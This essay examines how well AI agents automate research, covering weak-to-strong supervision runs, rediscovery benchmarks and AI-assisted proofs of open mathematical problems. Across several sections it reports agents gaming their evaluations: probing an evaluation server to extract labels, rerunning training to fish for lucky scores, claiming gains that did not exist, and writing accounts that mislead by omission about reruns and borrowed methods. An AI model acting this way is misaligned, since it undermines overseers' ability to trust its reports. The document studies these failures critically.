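People did more in this experiment than choose the directions, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, calls the only meaningful role a human played. They also chose the problem, built the datasets, balanced the labels to remove shortcuts, wrote the baselines and disqualified the cheating. Later evidence suggests that research ideas from people may matter less than this other work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), 30 runs that started from experienced researchers' ideas did no better than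 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. In another test, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The human ideas were specific proposals and the agents ran on a newer model, so these results don't contradict the benefit of vague directions in the earlier experiment.

### From chat to mathematics, code and a production model

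Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods from the chat task on two new tasks, judging whether mathematical answers were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They allowed retuning of the settings but no changes to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

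They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The technical account identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on chat, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. So one good method failed at production scale, and nobody has reported how the 0.97 method does at that scale.

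As in the speedruns, keeping the best of many attempts can reward luck, and Wen and colleagues accept that unlimited submissions made their test set more like a practice set. But the best method did almost as well on mathematics, where its score would have dropped sharply if it had come mainly from luck with the chat examples.

Repeated scoring also causes less of this overfitting than one might expect. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight datasets with repeated feedback, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning approach, at most 32 tokens long. The fresh agent largely matched the original result, and a description that short cannot record the peculiarities of thousands of test examples. When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to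 maximise the score above all else, the score was inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those false gains disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the model from a short description.

A method that can be described briefly can still exploit a quirk that runs through a whole dataset, though, as "choose the most common answer" can. The better explanation for the mixed results is that the agents' methods used real features of the chat data and the Qwen models that were weaker or missing elsewhere. The method that failed on code relied heavily on the student's judgement before training. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the untrained student is right 78% of the time on chat. A method that simply trusts the student then scores 0.9. If the student is right only 55% of the time on code, with the same teacher and ceiling, the same method scores −0.25.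 Something similar happened with Sonnet 4, whose preferences between two answers were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly what happens when agents aim at a single target. Their agents post-trained small models to reduce failures such as deception, and each method was scored by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. When given one benchmark to improve, the team closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark it had never seen and −11.9% on a third.

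In the main experiment, agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The top method beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten failures studied. The score was a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gives an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%.

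Even then, the last gains in score may add little. Chen and colleagues took methods from different points on the leaderboard and ran a separate audit, in which another model probes for bad behaviour in conversation. For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the leaderboard improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the middle method and the winner were too close to tell apart. They audited only four methods for each failure, but if the pattern holds, the difference between a good score and a nearly perfect one is a poor guide to how useful a method will be elsewhere.

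Agents can also work on a large model directly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for that same audit, so the result is evidence that working on a large model directly can work at production scale, but it doesn't test whether a method found on small models also works on large ones.

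### Four ways around the teacher

The agents in the April experiment also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model and which models were more often correct.
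- They ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted correct labels from the evaluation server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

The last trick works because the score is exact. In a test of 1,000 examples with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, one corrected answer raises the PGR by 0.005. Agents picked out the five examples they were least sure of and used the server to learn the answers. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours. Limiting the feedback may be more practical, since agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments did at least as well when they learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best.

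Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating, and the researchers had chosen the chat data for the main search partly because it was harder to exploit. They may have missed some cheating, but leaked chat labels couldn't have helped the best method on mathematics.

Trying to exploit random variation in scores seems to be common in this kind of set-up. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of similar agent teams at the research group Arcadia Impact, describes agents submitting near-duplicates for the same reason. In the group's most successful run, the metric hit its maximum almost at once. With nothing left to gain from the leaderboard, the agents devised harder tests and improved their methods against those.

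### Was it a fair contest?

The human baseline was much narrower than the agents' task. The two researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a total of 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, those hours would cost $16,800 before any computing costs, close to the $18,000 for the agents.

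Kirgis and colleagues describe the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison", which is about right. The agents clearly found something better than those four methods, since their best method was also well ahead on mathematics and code. We don't know how far two people would have got with another month, or with freedom to try new ideas.

For the follow-up, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from a larger group of 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't run an experiment and revise, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Neither study has a timed human baseline like RE-Bench's.

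### A problem suited to automation

Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single, objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. The short training runs also helped, because agents could test many ideas in five days. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They cite the experiment as an example of agents optimising a metric, and leave people the fuzzy task of judging whether the results generalise. Research without a single metric consists largely of such judgements.

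This problem is crisp only because the evaluation server had the correct labels, which it needed to compute a PGR. The agents used those scores to choose between methods. People supervising an AI whose work they can't check would have no such labels, so they couldn't run this search on the real task. They would have to find a method on problems they can check and trust that it also works on the real task. Burns and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in 2023, when they also compared their methods with the correct labels many times. They kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process so that they could test the methods on them afterward.

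## InnovationEval and ResearchGym: rediscovering a withheld method

The agents in Anthropic's experiment had to beat four tuned methods, and nobody knew what a good research team would have found next. A rediscovery test supplies that comparison by starting from a recent paper that introduces a new method. Its designers give an agent the paper's data, measure of success and older baseline methods, but withhold the new method. The agent's training data ends before the paper appeared. If the agent matches the paper's score, it has done something that people recently thought worth publishing, and it should not have been able to do so from memory.

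The designers also know that the target is reachable, because someone has reached it. So if an agent fails, the reason can't be that the problem has no solution, as it might be with an open problem.

### Five papers with the method removed

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) began *ResearchGym* with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. They used a language model to find papers with public code, objective scoring and modest hardware needs, which left 90, and then chose five by hand. Each paper became a task with several sub-tasks, usually the datasets or settings on which the paper had tested its method. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks in total, and the agent should prioritize one main sub-task in each task.

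One of the papers, *SD-LoRA*, is about teaching an image classifier new classes without making it forget the old ones. *Prioritized Generative Replay* trains a reinforcement-learning system on artificial experience, and *TIMING* identifies which parts of a time series led to a model's prediction. The other two deal with splitting materials-science text into tokens and with matching images to captions when the queries differ from the training data.

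To check the tasks, the researchers put each withheld method back and got close to the published score. They then ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times per task, with 12 hours on one GPU and $10 of model use. The table gives one measure from each main sub-task, and higher is always better.

| Task | Best supplied baseline | Withheld method | Agent's average | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
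| New image classes (accuracy) | 86.75 | 88.01 | 30.75 | 80.42 |
| Materials text (F1) | 84.40 | 85.35 | 13.95 | 41.85 |
| Images to captions (recall) | 60.65 | 63.35 | 37.42 | 58.95 |
| Time series (prediction change) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.329 | 0.589 |
| Replayed experience (return) | 3,395 | 4,102 | 580 | 1,407 |

The agent improved on the baseline in one of the 15 runs and produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

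The one success, on *TIMING*, also beat the published method, but on only one of the task's two main measures. Both measures remove the data points that an explanation marks as important and record how much the prediction changes, but they fill the gaps differently. On the first, the agent scored 0.589 against the paper's 0.463. On the second, it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the 0.573 of a baseline it had been given. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an overall improvement of 11.5%, which matches the average of a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second.

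The normalised score makes the failures look milder than they were, because it divides the agent's result by the paper's. The best run on new image classes gets 0.91 on accuracy, but submitting the supplied baseline unchanged would have got 0.99. Anthropic's experiment instead measured results as a fraction of the gap between baseline and paper, and on that scale the same run scores about −5.

### What one good run is worth

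The agent's normalised score averages 0.76 across the five tasks if only the best of three runs counts, and 0.39 if all three count. Garikaparthi and colleagues call this a gap between capability and reliability.

How much the gap matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. If every run had a 1-in-15 chance of beating the baseline, ten runs would give about an even chance of at least one success. The real chance surely varies by task, and one success in 15 is consistent with an average rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. Ten attempts require at most $100 in model use and five days on one GPU, which is little for a publishable method if a script can pick out the good run. Most of the saving disappears if an expert has to read ten papers to find it.

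Repeated attempts also help less when they are all alike. The researchers looked at more than 20 runs on the image-class task, and in every one the agent trained a small add-on to the network and penalised changes to parameters that mattered for earlier classes. It gave its versions names such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made them look more varied than they were. Agents rarely searched the literature for other approaches, although their instructions encouraged them to.

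More time did not help either. Performance levelled off after about nine hours, and when the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. Some failures were basic. One agent sent more than 55 messages checking on a training job without noticing that it had stalled. Another, which could run jobs in parallel, took empty logs to mean three jobs had failed and cancelled them all.

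The researchers also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and saw a similar gap. All these models date from 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

### The method that InnovationEval withheld

Epoch AI's InnovationEval applies the same design to newer models, with one paper and a much larger budget. Epoch published the first results in October 2026 in a report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), and a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026).

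*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced the withheld method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January 2026. SDPO is a post-training method that addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. When a language model writes a program that fails, the usual training signal is a single score for the whole attempt. The attempt may contain hundreds of tokens, most of them fine, and the score doesn't show which ones caused the failure.

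SDPO gets a more detailed signal by using the model as its own teacher. The model first attempts the problem. A second copy then receives the problem along with extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution, and goes through the first attempt token by token. At each position, the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next tokens. As *DemoPSD* (2026) sets it out, the quantity to minimise is the average over attempts of

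$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \;\|\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^*$ is the extra information, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before token $t$. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they agree. The teacher's side stays fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher.

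Suppose the model writes a loop that misses the last item in a list. At the loop's comparison, it gave "<" a probability of 90% and "<=" 10%. With the error message in its context, the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, so the KL term at that token is about 1.15. The error message doesn't change the probabilities at the token where the model named its variable, so the term there is zero. The correction therefore falls on the token that caused the bug. After training, the model should write the right comparison on its first attempt, without any error message.

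### Three thousand GPU-hours

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong baseline. They had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the allowance in PostTrainBench, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

In PostTrainBench an agent can do well by collecting good data and applying a standard method, but here the method itself had to be new. That is probably a harder kind of task for agents. In *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 tasks in language-model research, models scored higher on work with data than on work with algorithms. (Its software platform is also called ResearchGym but has no connection with the benchmark described above.)

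Of the two, only Sol made a measurable improvement. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But the method slowed training a lot, so Owen and Bye compared scores after similar elapsed times.

Suppose, for example, that the baseline scores 50 and SDPO reaches 60 after ten hours of training. An agent's method reaches 51.5 after ten hours, which is 15% of SDPO's gain, and 53.5 after 20 hours, which is 35%. The 15% figure is the fairer comparison because SDPO could also have been trained for 20 hours.

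Sol's figure fell to 15% after the time adjustment and a second correction, which counted only the part of the gain that Owen and Bye considered in scope and so excluded any improvement from repeating training runs. Even that 15% seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to, so it measures performance rather than invention. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the agent claimed it had.

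Sol's 15% resembles an older result from *MLRC-Bench*, in which the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entries in machine-learning competitions. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the InnovationEval models are far more capable and inventing a training algorithm to rival SDPO may be a much harder task than those competitions.

### How reruns create a false gain

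When their methods weren't working, both agents repeated almost the same training run again and again. Scores vary a little by chance from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best score can report an improvement even if its method is no better.

Suppose an agent adds a useless component to the baseline from the example above, which scores 50 on average. Eight runs give these scores:

49.1, 50.6, 48.8, 50.2, **51.7**, 49.5, 50.9, 49.2

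The average is 50, as it should be. But if the agent reports only the fifth run, it seems to have gained 1.7 points, or 17% of SDPO's gain. The error grows with more runs. With the same spread, the best of 100 would typically score about 52.5 and seem to achieve a quarter of SDPO's gain.

Choosing the best of several candidates is fine, and most tuning works this way, but the winning score is not a sound estimate of how good the method is. One remedy is to run the chosen method again with new random values and report the average of those runs, which would be about 50 in the example. METR did this in its speedrun study, and the apparent gains of two models disappeared. Another remedy is to give the baseline as many attempts as the new method and compare the best of each.

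ResearchGym's agents could also call the grader during a run, so selection may have raised their scores a little. But selection can't explain the success on *TIMING*, where the first measure rose by 0.141 and repeated runs of the baseline in the original paper had a standard deviation of 0.013.

According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both InnovationEval models recognised that rerunning would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The distinction doesn't affect the score, but it matters a good deal to anyone hoping to use such agents,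 because an agent that knows about a flaw and doesn't report it is harder to supervise than one that hasn't noticed it.

### Write-ups that oversold the work

The agents also exaggerated the novelty of their methods in their written accounts. They explained the new mechanisms at length, although these did very little. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had started from an existing method. Owen and Bye note that the accounts were not directly untrue, but misled by omission.

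A reader with only the write-up would have had trouble noticing this. Someone has to remove a mechanism and train again to find out whether it helped, and compare it with earlier work to find out whether it was new. In this case, the agent's private reasoning was the best evidence of where the idea came from. Epoch AI's researchers had the code and the transcripts and still had to check every result by hand. If an agent's output needs that much checking, it saves less labour than its running time suggests.

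The task gave the agents some encouragement to write this way, because it called for a novel technique and reporting honestly would have meant admitting failure. Human authors under similar pressure also emphasise what is new, but those submitting a method with no effect would usually know that reviewers might ask for a test with the component removed.

### Agents that already knew the method

Epoch AI designed the task for models whose training data did not include SDPO. Before the write-up was finished, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye ran two of them anyway, but those runs tested how well the models could implement SDPO rather than whether they could invent it.

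GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. Its account neither named the method nor mentioned using earlier work, but the model had searched the supplied code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. It then presented another change as its main contribution, although that change accounted for little of its score. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the published result.

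In one ResearchGym condition, the agent receives a short description of the withheld method's main idea, without code or settings. This did not close the gap, just as detailed hints often failed to in the NanoGPT speedrun benchmark. On the new image classes task, the hint did not change the agent's best accuracy. On the materials text task, it raised the normalised score from 0.49 in the best ordinary run to 0.83, still below the baseline. On the replayed experience task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but its program never generated any artificial experience to practise on. Its final return was 71, compared with about 4,100 in the paper. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution is a bigger obstacle than ideas.

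That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-5, but the hinted runs were few, and they don't rule out that the agents also had trouble coming up with ideas. An agent might have a 20% chance of thinking of a good method and a 30% chance of making it work. It would then succeed 6% of the time without help and 30% of the time when given the idea. The shortage of ideas is the larger obstacle for this agent, but an observer who saw it fail in 70% of hinted runs might blame execution alone. A study needs enough runs with and without the hint to estimate both success rates and separate the two obstacles, and neither study had many.

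The two difficulties also interact. Fable 5.1 probably knew that SDPO had worked for someone else, but still abandoned the method after bad early results. An agent that had thought of the idea independently would have had even less reason to persist. If it gave up because of a fault in the code or settings, it would appear in the logs to have rejected a good idea on the evidence. Prime Intellect saw this with Grok 4.5, which twice dropped a useful technique because of its own bugs. Some apparent failures of judgement may therefore be failures of implementation, and better coding could make agents look more inventive even without new ideas.

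### Why the test expires

A training cut-off is the date of the latest material in a model's training data. Choosing a paper published after that date is the main protection against contamination in a rediscovery test, but it lasts only until companies train their next models. For SDPO, it lasted less than nine months. The paper appeared in January 2026, and by October Epoch AI was already testing models that had learned about it in training.

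The protection is also imprecise, because a paper can appear online before its conference year. Three of ResearchGym's five papers come from ICLR, which posts submissions months before it meets. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out near the end of 2025, may well have seen some of the papers in training. Even a model whose training data ends before a paper appeared has read the earlier work that led to the method, but the human researchers had read that work too, so that part of the comparison is fair.

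An agent with web access could look up a method it had never seen in training. Garikaparthi and colleagues limited searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers. The agent can still read the literature as a researcher would, but the researchers have to find every page that could reveal the method. Epoch AI cut off internet access, which is safer but removes literature search from the test.

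Designers can check the transcript afterwards for signs that a model remembered the method. Astra's search for "SDPO" was an obvious sign. But a model can use a remembered idea without naming it, so a transcript without such signs is weaker evidence that the model didn't know the method than a training cut-off that clearly predates the paper.

Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise, which will require new papers, so scores from different rounds will not be directly comparable. If next year's agents achieve 40% of the gain from another method, they may be better researchers, or the second method may have been easier to find. Running old models on the new paper would help separate these explanations, as long as the old models remain available. Another option is to use finished but unpublished research, as in the shadow evaluations that AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended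 AI research* describes.

### One paper as the yardstick

Keeping the best result can also distort the human side of the comparison. Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and all five of ResearchGym's papers had won distinction at a conference. Nobody knows how many teams worked on the same problems and found nothing. An agent that gets 15% of SDPO's gain falls well short of one successful paper, but a typical research team with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall short. A control group of human researchers who had not read the paper would settle this, but it would be expensive, and the best-qualified researchers would probably have read it.

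Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. Two leading models failed in a well-funded attempt, which is good evidence that they can't do this kind of work on demand. It is weaker evidence about how often they would find something useful across many problems, because InnovationEval has so far used only one problem.

Both benchmarks score performance, so an agent can match SDPO without reinventing it, and later research suggests that other solutions exist. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), published a month after SDPO, also uses feedback to improve a model's first attempts. It has the model write a corrected second attempt and trains it to produce such answers on the first try, whereas SDPO marks the first attempt token by token.

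An agent could beat the human result, and score above 100%, by finding a method better than SDPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that methods of SDPO's type can settle on a model that is worse than the best one available, and proposes an alternative called DistIL.

It would get that credit only if the advantage appeared on the chosen measures. Researchers usually pick tests that can show their method's strengths, and a rediscovery test uses the same ones. An agent might instead find a technique that needs half the memory, or one that helps on a kind of problem the paper never considered, and score nothing. The original SDPO paper itself reports that models trained with the method reason more concisely and avoid losing skills they already had, but a score expressed as a percentage of SDPO's performance gain counts neither benefit.

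## Open mathematical problems: correct answers and uncertain credit

A rediscovery test stops working once newer models have been trained on the answer. Open mathematical problems avoid this because they have no known answer. They also make good fixed targets because they are stated exactly and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows how hard an open problem is. It may be beyond anyone's reach, in which case a failed attempt shows very little about the agent. There is also no human result to compare against.

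The work of checking an answer depends on its form. If the question asks for an example, a short program can often test it. A written proof needs expert readers, who may take months. A computer can check every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in over 17 million lines of Lean. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported a week later that several independent programs had accepted the proof and that it proved the intended theorem.

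### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026, after a pilot version. By the time it announced the pilot in *FrontierMath*, AI systems had solved a few problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it was hard to tell how much those problems mattered or how seriously people had tried to solve them. The benchmark therefore uses problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

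According to a call for contributors on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, contributors must supply an account of each problem's history and significance, an exact statement to give to the AI, and a program called a verifier that tests proposed solutions. An editorial board of mathematicians helped choose the problems and sort them into tiers of significance. One member, Thomas Bloom, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that all the problems are reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians. He doubts that any list could do better, because tastes differ so much.

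One problem asks for a curve with an associated point whose order is a prime of at least 31. The order is the smallest number of copies of the point that add up to zero. Nobody knows of such a curve, but a computer could check a proposed one very quickly. A proof that no such curve exists would also settle the question, but a program designed to check curves could not accept it. Requiring a verifier therefore favours problems whose answer is a single object.

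In Epoch AI's own tests, each model gets four runs per problem, with web search and code execution tools and up to a million tokens of output per run. Nobody helps with the mathematics during these runs. If a solution passes the verifier, a mathematician must confirm it before it counts towards the main score. People outside Epoch AI can also submit solutions, which may involve any amount of human help.

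Companies can buy access to the verifiers, and Epoch AI names OpenAI as the only buyer so far. A company with a verifier can test thousands of candidates privately and announce the one that passes. An object that meets the conditions is a legitimate solution however many others failed, but a result found this way is hard to compare with one from four runs.

### First Proof

For *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already proved the answers but had never shared the questions publicly, and they published the proofs in encrypted form. The questions appeared on 5 February 2026, and the answers became readable on 13 February.

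First Proof is closer to a rediscovery test than a set of open problems, because mathematicians had already solved its problems but not yet published the solutions. This protects it against contamination better than a training cut-off does, but solving its problems is less significant than solving a real open problem. Scientific American describes the answers as lemmas, small results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. Daniel Spielman, one of the organisers, said that nearly all papers about using language models came from the companies selling them and read a little like advertisements.

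The exercise tests only the last and best-specified stage of research. By the time a mathematician can write down a lemma, they have already chosen a subject, found a promising approach and worked out which intermediate result they need.

First Proof has no verifiers, so experts had to read the proofs. Google DeepMind entered an agent called Aletheia. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that most of the experts DeepMind consulted judged six of the ten answers correct, though they disagreed about one of the six, and that nobody helped the agent with the mathematics. OpenAI first thought six of its own answers were probably right, then reduced this to five. Its staff disclosed more involvement. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed text between it and ChatGPT. For some problems,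 they chose the best of several attempts themselves.

The scores of six out of ten and five out of ten therefore can't be compared directly. OpenAI's staff did part of the work when they picked the best attempt, because recognising a correct proof among several plausible ones takes skill. The disagreement over one of Aletheia's answers also shows that mathematicians don't always agree quickly on whether a proof is correct, even though they share a standard of proof.

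### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about $2n$ pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, points one unit apart are five grid spacings apart. Because $5^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$, each point has 12 such neighbours, which gives about $6n$ pairs. If the spacing is chosen well as the grid grows, the number of pairs rises slightly faster than $n$, though more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

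In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that reaches $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta$. Nobody can confirm this for an infinite family by counting pairs, so the result needed a proof that people could check.

OpenAI chose the problem and its staff ran the model. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that they gave the model the conjecture "and walked away". The historian Rodrigo Ochigame, quoted in *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* (2026), said that OpenAI had not disclosed its prompts, training data or how much computing it used. But a reader's comment on a computer science blog states that, according to OpenAI's paper, an AI wrote the prompt. Both accounts could be true if the paper describes how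 the prompt was made but doesn't give enough detail to repeat the experiment. Without the computing figure, outsiders can't estimate how many attempts failed first.

Much more is public about what happened afterwards. OpenAI's staff checked the proof, then asked outside mathematicians to check it too. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, wrote a companion paper with a shorter, simplified and slightly more general version of the proof. One of the nine, Will Sawin, wrote a separate paper that improved the result and gave an explicit value for the exponent. Bloom, quoted in Campfyre's *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*, said the AI's original proof was completely valid but that people had significantly improved it.

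The proof applies existing tools from number theory to a problem where nobody had made them work. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American. Under METR's scheme for speedrun records, an unexpected use of ideas from another area counts as deep, so the lack of new tools doesn't make this result routine.

### The Jacobian conjecture

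The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers to another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. An example is

$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y)$$

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this map it equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\; v)$, undoes it. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

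Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on the social network X in July 2026. It is a polynomial map in three variables that has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant but no inverse. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. To check the original map, one calculates the determinant and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

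Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof-checking system Isabelle to confirm that the map is a counterexample, and others checked it in Lean on the day of the announcement. The paper reports that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with "prompting the question" and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The wording leaves it unclear whether Mathew suggested the problem to Alpöge or typed it into the model. The work took a weekend, but no one has reported how much Alpöge steered the model or how many candidates it discarded. These details matter a great deal for judging whether Fable could do something similar without a skilled mathematician, though they don't affect whether the conjecture is false.

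### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is a minimum spanning tree. With $m$ possible links, an algorithm needs time at least proportional to $m$ to read the costs. Researchers had long known a method that makes random choices and takes time proportional to $m$ on average. Without randomness, the best proven bound was slightly worse, by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any real network.

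In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra. The three authors verified, simplified and clarified its work, and presumably also chose the problem and wrote the prompts. The quoted statement doesn't establish how many attempts there were or who selected among them.

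In 2002, two researchers published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as any algorithm that works by comparing costs could be, but nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, the 2002 algorithm must already run in linear time. The AI's contribution would then be mainly the knowledge that linear time is possible, rather than a faster program.

| | Unit distance | Jacobian | Spanning trees |
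|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the problem** | OpenAI | Alpöge or Mathew | Presumably the three authors |
| **Prompted** | OpenAI staff, perhaps with an AI-written prompt | Alpöge or Mathew | Presumably the three authors |
| **Selected among attempts** | Not disclosed | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Checked** | OpenAI staff, then outside mathematicians | Several people, with proof-checking software | The three authors |
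| **Rewrote or explained** | Nine outside mathematicians | Tao, among others | The three authors |

### Rating autonomy and significance

Headlines tend to run together how much the AI did and how much the result matters. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rating these separately. A letter describes autonomy. H means mainly human work with some help from AI, C means that both contributed substantially, and A means that the AI worked essentially on its own. A number describes significance:

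| Level | Significance |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty |
| 1 | Minor novelty |
| 2 | Publishable research |
| 3 | Major advance |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough |

Feng and colleagues rated none of their own results above 2. The three results described above seem to deserve at least a 3, since each settled a question that specialists had worked on for decades. The unit distance proof is A3 by OpenAI's account, and the spanning tree algorithm is A3 by its authors' account. The Jacobian counterexample could be A3 or C3, depending on what Alpöge did that weekend.

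Two less famous papers show how much the letter depends on careful disclosure. *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found the first proof and that the authors then simplified it "through extensive interactions with the model", verified it and rewrote it. That is probably A2, though the simplification may have involved enough human mathematics to make it C2. *Tight Query Depth of Recursive Randomized Greedy MIS* (2026) is clearly C2. Its authors proved a special case and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the idea, along with several failed attempts to extend it. The model then supplied an observation that was crucial for the general case.

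The autonomy letter indicates only who produced the mathematics. A result can therefore be rated A even if people spent months checking it, or if an expert picked the problem because it looked within the model's reach. Anyone using such ratings to predict what AI can do without people would also need a record of this human work.

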